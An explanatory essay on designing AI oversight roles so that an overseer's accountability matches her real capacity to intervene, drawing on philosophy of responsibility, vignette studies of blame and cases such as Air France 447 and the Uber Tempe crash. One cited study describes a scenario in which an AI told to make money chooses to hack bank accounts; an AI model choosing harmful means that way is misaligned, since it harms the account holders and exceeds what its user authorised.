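# Designing AI oversight roles so that accountability matches the power to intervene

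## What an oversight role is and when a person can really intervene

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system at work and steps in when it errs. It matters in medical diagnosis, hiring, air traffic control and automated driving. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to designate the person, train them and give them a place in its structure. They judge its success by whether harms become rarer and milder.

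The overseer is the person assigned to oversee the AI system. The oversight role consists of the overseer's duties and the time, information, tools, authority and workload that come with them. The role designer is whoever sets those conditions, usually the developer, the deployer, or both. The developer (called the provider in EU law) is the organisation that builds the system and its controls. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and staffs the role.

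In a hypothetical case, a remote supervisor watches twelve delivery drones on a screen. Her span of control, the number of systems, agents or decisions that one overseer is responsible for at a time, is twelve. One drone miscalculates its descent over a pavement. An alert sounds four seconds before impact, leaving her that long to find the right drone, see what is wrong and send a command. She does not manage it in time, and the drone injures a pedestrian.

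People who read about the accident may blame the supervisor, which means judging her morally at fault. Any observer can do this, well informed or not. Her employer may hold her accountable, which means she has to answer for the outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as dismissal. A court may hold somebody liable, which means ordering them to pay compensation or imposing a penalty. One of these often applies without the others. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The drone company might therefore owe damages even though no court would convict anyone, and the public might blame the supervisor whatever she was able to do.

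Whether she deserves the blame is a separate question, one of moral responsibility. Much depends on her capacity to intervene, meaning the real chance that she notices the failure, understands it in time, has permission to act and can stop the harm. A nominal overseer has the formal power to intervene but little or no capacity to do so in practice. Such a person can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

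### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to reduce a system's risks: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if her stop button does not work or if her workplace ignores her interventions by default.

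An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation to reduce the risk. She has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, though she can still be unsure about much of this.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job itself if, for example, watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The oversight then fails even though nobody was negligent in the usual sense. Sterz and colleagues count a split-second reflex, such as hitting the stop button just before a robot injures a worker, as self-controlled, though they concede that one could see it differently.

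Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk and give proper weight to the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour may have full power, knowledge and self-control, but the oversight is still ineffective.

The drone supervisor's main problems are knowledge and power. Sterz and colleagues note that having only a few seconds' warning can hinder epistemic access. If she has only a split second to override the system, time pressure can also remove her causal power, even when the button on her console works.

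Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together suffice for moral responsibility. Most philosophical accounts of responsibility share three elements: a causal connection between the person and the event, sufficient knowledge, and a certain autonomy. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by those elements, which are the same as their own conditions. It therefore follows by definition, rather than from evidence, that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They caution against treating their definition as a legal one. Under this definition, a careless or malicious overseer who could have prevented the harm remains responsible, because responsibility doesn't require good intentions. A well-meaning overseer who was nonetheless ineffective must have lacked power, knowledge or self-control,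 so she was not responsible for failing to prevent the harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or the lack of one, without adequate checking, and it grows when the system has worked well for a long time. Sterz and colleagues allow the resulting carelessness to be interpreted either as a problem of self-control, which would at least partly excuse the overseer, or as a drift in her intentions, which would not. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given context. Deployers can measure parts of it, for example by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the overseer's workload and counting how many she catches, but these measurements don't establish where the threshold should lie.

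Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and separate two preconditions of a successful intervention, oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Oversight capability is the overseer's authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with others who share the work. Intervention feasibility depends on whether the action is available at that moment, whether it addresses the risk, and how much time, effort and possible harm it involves. Suppose the drone supervisor has ten years' experience and full authority to ground any aircraft. Her capability is high, but if the landing command takes six seconds to work, or if the only place to land is a busy road, intervention is not feasible and more training would not have helped the pedestrian.

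This scheme counts willingness as part of capability, which is sensible for predicting whether somebody will intervene but causes a problem for assigning accountability. An overseer who could have stopped the drone but did not care to should not be able to plead low capability. When deciding who should answer for a harm, it is better to treat willingness separately from capability, as Sterz and colleagues do.

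Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from slower kinds. Four seconds may be too short for the supervisor to intervene, but an engineer who reviews weeks of flight logs might see that the drones misjudge descents over narrow pavements, and could have the model retrained. The person best placed to prevent the next injury may therefore work outside the control room. To help organisations notice such cases, the framework includes a template for recording who monitors what and who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. This is evidence that the template reveals gaps, but the exercise did not test whether overseers then catch more errors.

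### Tracking and tracing

Unlike the conditions so far, which concern a single overseer, meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines. It requires that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. The idea comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant.

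Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A phobia can keep the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing produces decisions that are not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and arrive at two necessary conditions.

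The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition because it had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that avoided pedestrians only because its training images showed them in dark clothing would have the same defect.

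The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap because the necessary understanding is split between the two groups.

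A system can meet both conditions without relying on the overseer at the screen. The reasons it tracks may be those of designers or legislators, and the tracing may end with an engineer. A drone fleet could therefore meet both conditions while its supervisor remained a nominal overseer. A claim of meaningful human control is thus little evidence that the supervisor herself could have done anything.

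Tracing can also link responsibility to earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, a person may have to answer for knowingly accepting an unmanageable role. This reasoning has a limit, because a pilot who checks an aircraft before a flight still relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work he cannot repeat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if he cannot act through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace to those people or to the designers, who should build systems that operators can check beforehand. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that if people can show they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage, there is a clear basis for settling accountability.

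*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Suryana and colleagues applied the two conditions outside philosophy, in a study of 103 users of Tesla's partially automated cars. They found gaps between expectation and reality, and inconsistent adherence to protocol. The method identifies where control fails but doesn't produce a compliance score.

### Responsibility should not exceed ability

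A more direct rule for designing roles comes from engineering. In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on highly automated vehicles, proposed that a person's ability to control a system should not be smaller than their authority over it, and that their authority should not be smaller than their responsibility. In short:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here includes skill and resources such as time and tools. Authority is what the person is permitted to do. The signs compare portions of a control task, so the rule doesn't require anyone to measure responsibility in units. The drone supervisor has authority over twelve drones but the ability to help perhaps one of them within a four-second window, so holding her responsible for all twelve breaks the rule.

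Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, adopt the rule as part of an attempt to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can build. In their version, a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. They object to making people scapegoats for whatever goes wrong, and they warn that having final authority on paper is not enough. A manager who merely signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations has the authority to decide but has stopped exercising the ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies the principle to AI systems that write software, advising readers to align accountability with actual control, and labels the support for it "directional evidence". That label seems accurate, because the case for the rule rests on fairness and sound design, and no experiment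 has yet shown that organisations that follow it have fewer accidents.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Should not exceed" sets a ceiling, so people may bear less blame or accountability than their ability and authority warrant, but not more. "Commensurate" suggests a proportional share, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that agents who exert more control carry more responsibility. Both readings give a nominal overseer little to answer for, because she has little ability to intervene. They differ when the overseer is capable. If the drone supervisor has a full minute, a clear camera view and a command that works, but ignores the alert, a ceiling would permit her employer to excuse her completely. The proportional reading makes her answer for her part, so it is the stronger ground for keeping overseers answerable.

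A proportional share has the weakness of depending on what everyone else could do. If the developer and the deployer persuade an inquiry that they had hardly any control over the drone, the supervisor's share grows even though she still had only four seconds to act. A ceiling on her responsibility prevents this. Using both is sensible, because the ceiling protects people who could not act and the share holds accountable those who could. Responsibility also need not be a fixed total to be divided. On Sterz and colleagues' account, an overseer and a deployer who both had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with a risk are both responsible for it.

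When an overseer is accountable for more than she can control, the role's designer can correct the mismatch in two ways. One way is to increase her ability to control, with earlier warnings, fewer drones, better displays, training, or a fallback state that the drone enters by itself while she works out what is happening. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, stress that the ability to control depends strongly on the design of the system and its surroundings and is not a matter of chance. The other way is to lower her accountability until it matches what she can do.

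Increasing the supervisor's capacity to intervene and reducing their accountability both satisfy the rule, but reducing accountability only makes the role fairer, while greater capacity also makes the drone less dangerous to the pedestrian. Reducing accountability is still the right correction when no practical change would give a human enough time to intervene, provided that someone with real control, most likely the role designer, answers for the harm instead. It is also incomplete, because an employer can rewrite the supervisor's contract but cannot control whether observers blame a person who could have done nothing.

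## Whether people blame overseers who could not have prevented the harm

If people readily excused anyone who could not have acted, an overseer in name only would have little to fear from the public, and the argument for changing the role would rest mainly on safety. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested whether people do this, mostly with vignettes, in which participants read a short invented story about an accident and rate how responsible each party is.

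An overseer can be unable to prevent a harm in three ways. She may have no control at all, like a passenger in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. She may have a control but too little time to use it, like the drone supervisor who had four seconds' warning. Or she may have a working control and enough time for an alert person to use it, but her attention has lapsed, perhaps because she has spent hours watching a reliable system. People judge these cases differently, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

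### Impaired attention

The most direct test comes from partially automated driving, where a person supervises a car that drives itself for long stretches. For *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) recruited 250 licensed drivers through an online panel and excluded twelve who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. In every story, the car drives itself for a long time, then encounters a situation it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

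The stories differ only in what Robyn was doing beforehand. In one, Robyn was watching the road attentively. In two others, Robyn looked away on purpose, for a few seconds to find a podcast or for a few minutes to read news articles. In the remaining two, Robyn's mind wandered, briefly to dinner or completely to holiday plans.

Participants rated on 100-point scales how aware Robyn was and whether Robyn could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were on separate scales, so they could hold all three fully responsible, or none of them.

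Participants rated Robyn, the driver, as less aware when distracted. The fitted model puts awareness at about 81 out of 100 for the attentive driver and about 34 on average for the distracted drivers. Participants who rated Robyn as less aware also rated Robyn as less able to take over, but the ability ratings had no significant effect on responsibility. Participants held Robyn primarily responsible, rating the car about 65 points lower and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. They blamed a distracted Robyn more than an attentive one, but how long the distraction lasted and whether Robyn had chosen it made no significant difference. They also did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to act.

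These judgments conflict with the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability, which Beckers and colleagues used as their benchmark. The conflict is not conclusive, though, because people can see distraction itself as a fault. A driver who opens a news article becomes less able to take over by neglecting their one remaining job. Participants may have blamed Robyn more for this neglect, partly offsetting any reduction in blame for the lower ability. Their written explanations fit this reading. Many argued that Robyn had a duty to supervise, had voluntarily chosen to use such a car, and should have known from the manual what it required.

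Participants used similar arguments about the daydreamers and the news readers, even though nobody decides to let their mind wander. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether participants properly considered this difference, so the daydreaming stories don't settle the matter. The published summary of the stories also says the long daydream lasted "a few seconds", the same as the short one. If participants read that wording, it would have made the comparison between short and long distraction less clear.

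The attentive driver has no such fault, but participants thought that an attentive Robyn was well aware of the situation and better able to respond. They may therefore have thought that Robyn could have prevented the crash and failed to. None of the five stories has a driver who was clearly both blameless and unable to act.

The statistics are also compatible with a modest reduction in responsibility for less able drivers. Beckers and colleagues estimated that each extra point of rated ability went with 0.07 points more responsibility, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23. A driver whom participants rated 50 points less able would therefore receive between 3.5 points more responsibility and 11.5 points less. Even the largest reduction in that range is far from proportional. The estimate also rests on participants' own opinions of Robyn's ability, which the researchers influenced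 but did not set.

The study shows that people who accept that a lapse of attention made a driver less able to act do not treat the lapse as much of an excuse. That seems fair when the driver was reading the news. It is harder to defend when the driver's mind drifted because supervising a reliable machine is dull. Sterz and colleagues count such drifting as a possible loss of self-control without negligence. Participants may not have known how common it is. Of the 250 recruits, 137 never drove a partially automated car and 64 rarely did, and Beckers and colleagues did not tell them about the research on how poorly people perform when a car suddenly hands back control.

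### A control that nobody could use

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, compared accidents involving AI systems with and without a manual mode, which lets the human take back control. Participants blamed the human more when the system had one. Arnestad and colleagues conclude that this happens even when the human lacks the time or ability to use the manual mode.

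*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), a commentary for the American Council on Science and Health, describes one of the experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a person who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it accidentally swerves into traffic and severely injures two people. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and half read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants condemned the owner more in the second version. They generally considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so when the car had a manual mode.

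The pattern was the same in stories from three other settings. In one, a surgical robot mistook a healthy artery for a tumour. In another, an AI radiologist missed an early cancer. In the third, a stock-picking program put all of a widow's money into a company that went bankrupt hours later.

These comparisons come closer to the position of a nominal overseer than the distraction stories do, because the owner does nothing careless at the moment of the crash. But they don't isolate the effect of having a control that can't be used in time. The crash story, as Dinerstein quotes it, leaves out how long the owner had to react, so participants could have imagined a quick person grabbing the wheel. They could also have blamed the owner for choosing the autonomous mode. Researchers could test this more directly by telling participants that no human could have used the manual mode in time and measuring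 how much of the extra blame remained.

Arnestad and colleagues addressed part of this problem by asking 454 Americans to judge a case in which an autonomous car injures a child. Some participants learned that the AI was as likely as a human to make a mistake, and others that it was less likely. According to Dinerstein, participants blamed the car's owner even when the AI was the better driver. In that case, leaving the car in charge was safer on average, so they blamed the owner for a decision that a careful person might well have made.

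In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control to a person. He gave thirty jury-eligible Americans sixteen accident reports. In each, the AI told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how out of practice the driver was, how difficult the situation was, and whether the accident happened within minutes of the handoff or at least half an hour later. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

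The average was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. People may think it is silly to blame a program, so Avery repeated the experiment with the AI's developers at the other end of the scale, and then with the company that had created it. The average was 12.5 for the developers and 15.4 for the company. Another group of 35 answered separate questions about blame, cause and legal liability, and again assigned all three mainly to the driver.

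In some of these reports, a driver who had hardly touched the wheel for weeks suddenly had to take over in a dangerous situation, such as a torrential rainstorm. Participants still faulted the driver, whose position was close to the drone supervisor's. The groups were small, but the effect was very large. However, participants rated fault on a single scale, so someone who thought the driver and the company were both seriously at fault could only mark the middle. The averages therefore show whether participants blamed the driver or the company more, but not how much they blamed the company.

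Rating each party separately avoids this. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two experiments about a hospital where an AI triage tool misclassifies a patient, who dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

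In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse was either "in the loop" (every decision needed human authorisation), "on the loop" (humans intervened only when necessary) or "out of the loop" (humans had no control once the tool was running). Participants rated the nurse's responsibility very similarly in and on the loop. They do not seem to have made any allowance for the harder task on the loop, where the nurse has to notice on her own that something is wrong, without the occasion to check every patient that authorising each decision provides.

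In the second experiment, 520 people also learned whether the arrangement met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, although the effects were modest, explaining roughly 2% and 3% of the variation. Blame for the nurse did not change significantly. If this holds more widely, an overseer cannot count on evidence of poor design to reduce the blame she receives, even when it increases the blame on others.

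### No control at all

People do blame a person less when that person plainly has no way to intervene. Beckers and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which the public shifted responsibility for crashes of fully autonomous cars without a switch, steering wheel or pedals to the vehicle or its maker. In the hospital experiments, participants' ratings of the nurse differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations between the out-of-the-loop arrangement and the other two, probably because they held her less responsible when she had no part in the decision.

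This is the best evidence that people care about ability. It may also help explain why they blamed the drivers in Avery's reports so harshly. Anyone can see that a car has no steering wheel, but it takes some knowledge of human reaction times to see that a steering wheel was useless in the two seconds when it mattered.

People can hold someone partly responsible for harm that person had no control over. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants, comparing the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of them controlled the vehicle, and each vehicle caused the same injury to a pedestrian. Participants held the two users of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The result was the same in China and South Korea, and whether or not the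 user was in the car. Participants expected the users of driverless cars to foresee what using one could lead to, although they did not believe these users had more control over the driving.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the comparison is different. People hold somebody in a driverless car less responsible than somebody who could have taken the wheel, but more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. It is unclear how far this applies to overseers, because the owner of a driverless car chose to buy it and the taxi passenger chose to get in, whereas an employee usually supervises whatever system her employer has bought. If people blame users for failing to foresee the risks, the employer who chose the system deserves that blame more than the employee who supervises it.

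### Whether people single out the human

Observers might also blame overseers simply because they find it easier to blame a human than a machine. If so, giving the supervisor more time and fewer drones would do little to protect her reputation after an accident.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested this with stories about cars that have a primary driver, who steers, and a secondary driver, who monitors and can override. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car kills a pedestrian. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake. Making the mistake raised a driver's blame by 64 points out of 100 in the first study and 58 in the second, while whether the driver was a human or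 a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, both drivers made a mistake: the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the secondary driver failed to correct the course. In these cases, participants in all five studies blamed the human more than the machine, but the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | Material | Extra blame on the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
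| 1 | 786 | Crashes with clear errors | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same, for cars shared by a human and a machine | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Crashes presented as newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Newspaper articles, nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

The gap was smallest in the sample that best represents the American public. Participants in that study blamed both heavily, giving the machine about 66 points and the human about 68. The secondary driver did not consistently receive more blame than the primary one, despite having the last chance to prevent the crash. These stories describe overseers who could have acted but did not. The secondary driver kept the car on course rather than swerving into the next lane, and nothing suggests that swerving was impossible.

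Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, reached a similar conclusion in three studies with 628 participants. The stories, set in driving, medicine and the military, involved a human and a machine acting independently, neither supervising the other. Participants blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, and the effect was no different for humans than for machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

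People blame humans more when nobody knows what caused the error. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, told 602 people about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An investigation had found the team responsible for either a serious error, falsifying clients' financial information, or a minor one, putting the wrong file numbers on their applications. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the employee about 65 points when the other member was an AI system and 51 to 54 when it was a colleague. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

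In a later study, outside observers gave the employee 64 points of responsibility when the employee worked with an AI system and 55 when the employee worked with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies, but the effect appeared in all four, including those in which participants imagined themselves as the employee. The stories left out who had made the error and whether the employee could have caught it. People therefore seem to assign more responsibility to the human by default when these facts are missing, as they often are just after an accident.

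People can also blame the AI more than the human who used it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a user who tells an AI system to generate money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 people, varied what the user had asked for. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points and the AI 47. When the user had only set the goal and the AI had chosen the means, they gave the user 50 points and the AI 74.

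When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done before, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than they had judged the AI, holding humans to a stricter standard for the same conduct. When the developer was added to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause than before. In the hospital experiments, by contrast, blaming the IT staff and the board did not reduce blame for the nurse. One possible reason is that the nurse had an operating role in the decision, while the user had only typed a request and had no duty to watch what happened next.

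When it is clear who made the mistake, participants in the studies mostly blame that party, human or machine. The studies therefore do not support the idea that people blame humans regardless of the facts. But an overseer's job is to catch errors, so an uncorrected error can look like her mistake even if she had no chance to correct it.

### When people take ability into account

Some experiments do find that blame depends on what a person could have done. Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, studied blame for an AI's wrong classifications in connection with a mushroom-picking game. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the harm. People's tendency to blame themselves was related to whether they could have recognised the wrong classification.

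Blame here depends on how much power to intervene people think the overseer had, and outsiders can easily overestimate it. The drone supervisor has a job title, a console and a command that grounds aircraft. A news photograph can show all of these, but not that the supervisor had only four seconds to act.

Avery tested whether an explanation changes people's minds. He first asked 130 people who was at fault when a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, where $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and researchers later suspected racial bias. The recommendation came from an AI system in one version and from a human expert in the other. Ratings ran from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), with 50 meaning equal fault. They averaged 37.6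 in the AI version and 46.8 in the human version, and only the AI average differed significantly from 50.

In a follow-up with eighty people, the adviser was always an AI system, but half the participants also read about research showing that handoffs disadvantage the person who receives control. The average was 49.4 for those participants and 38.3 for the rest, so the information removed the extra fault that people had placed on the judge.

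This result is encouraging for overseers but fragile. Each group had only forty people, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the text stated plainly that handoffs set the human up for failure, which an opposing lawyer would dispute in a real case. A score of 49 also means that the judge still shares the fault equally with the AI. The judge had some power to intervene, too, since a judge who has to review each case can in principle reject a recommendation.

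In the driving study, the few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions and a tendency to get distracted, held Robyn less responsible, which supports Avery's result. People probably overlook inability partly because they don't know about it, not only because they consider it irrelevant. The premise that people give little weight to inability when they assign blame is therefore too broad. They give it considerable weight when they can see that the person had no control at all, and some weight when somebody explains a hidden handicap. They give it very little when a control exists and nobody explains why it was useless, which is the usual position of a nominal overseer.

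### Overrides that attract blame without adding safety

An override that nobody can use in time cannot prevent the harm, but it may still change who gets blamed. The overseer is likely to be blamed more, as the manual-mode experiments suggest, and the machine is likely to be blamed less. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, participants gave a machine 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian when it drove alone, and 59.5 points for the same failure when a human was there to monitor it.

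In another experiment by Arnestad and colleagues, most of the 97 American participants preferred a self-driving car with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better. A manufacturer that adds a manual mode can therefore please its customers and take less of the blame for crashes, even if nobody could use it in an emergency. None of these studies shows that companies add overrides for this reason. However, Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when both the driver and the car make mistakes, which would weaken the pressure on companies to improve their cars.

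An override that comes too late for one kind of failure may still be valuable for another, so designers should not remove every override that is sometimes too late. Suppose the drone supervisor gets four seconds' warning of a bad descent but two minutes' warning of a failing battery. Her landing command is a safeguard against the battery failure, and removing it to protect her from blame would endanger people on the ground. For bad descents, the company should not count the command as a safeguard. It could instead have the drone stop and hover whenever its height readings disagree, and state in the supervisor's job description that correcting descents is not her task.

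We don't know whether such a statement would protect her. Blame shifted when there was no steering wheel and fell when handoffs were explained, but none of these experiments tested a written limit on an overseer's duties. The limit would at least leave her fully answerable for the battery. If she had two minutes and a working command but ignored the alert, people would blame her for her own mistake.

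## How blame settles on overseers in real failures

In a vignette experiment, the researcher decides what happened and tells participants everything at once. After a real accident, the facts emerge over months, and the press, investigators and courts learn different parts at different times. Whom they blame depends partly on what they learn first.

### How a moral crumple zone forms

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crush in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame. This can happen accidentally or intentionally.

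Four steps recur in Elish's cases, though she does not set them out as a fixed sequence. A design decision reduces the operator's control, but the operator stays formally in charge. The system then fails and leaves the operator to handle the problem when it is hardest to solve. Afterwards, people trace the causes back only as far as the last human at the controls.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, went through all four. On an Airbus, a computer processes the pilot's inputs and, in its normal mode, overrides any that would cause a stall. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in such aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. The rules had not changed to reflect this. US regulations, for example, still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft.

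When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection shut off. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

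French investigators listed the sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and response among the causes. American news outlets led with the pilots. One CNN story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish also points to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed, even though decades of research show that people handle such handovers badly.

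Her other main case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

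In both cases, official investigators looked beyond the operators, so the fourth step describes public attention better than it describes formal inquiries. However, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish's evidence about public attention is a selection of headlines and quotations, not a systematic count of coverage.

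### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

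| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
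| 0.2 | The system sounds its first alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. The designers also had not accounted for jaywalkers, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators said they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks.

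Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Once it ended, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

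The operator's job was to watch the road. If it had been to respond to alerts, she would have had a fifth of a second, far less than the drone supervisor's four seconds. But the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

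The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in roughly the three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before it happened, but the tablet's data showed otherwise. She had some capacity to intervene and gave it up, so she was not a purely nominal overseer.

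Uber's decisions made that lapse more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the logging with a tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. The operator no longer had a colleague who might notice hazards she missed and whose presence reminded her of her duties. She also sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

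Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The division had still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use in less than a year, retraining nine and dismissing nine. It therefore had reason to know the problem went beyond one person. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance.

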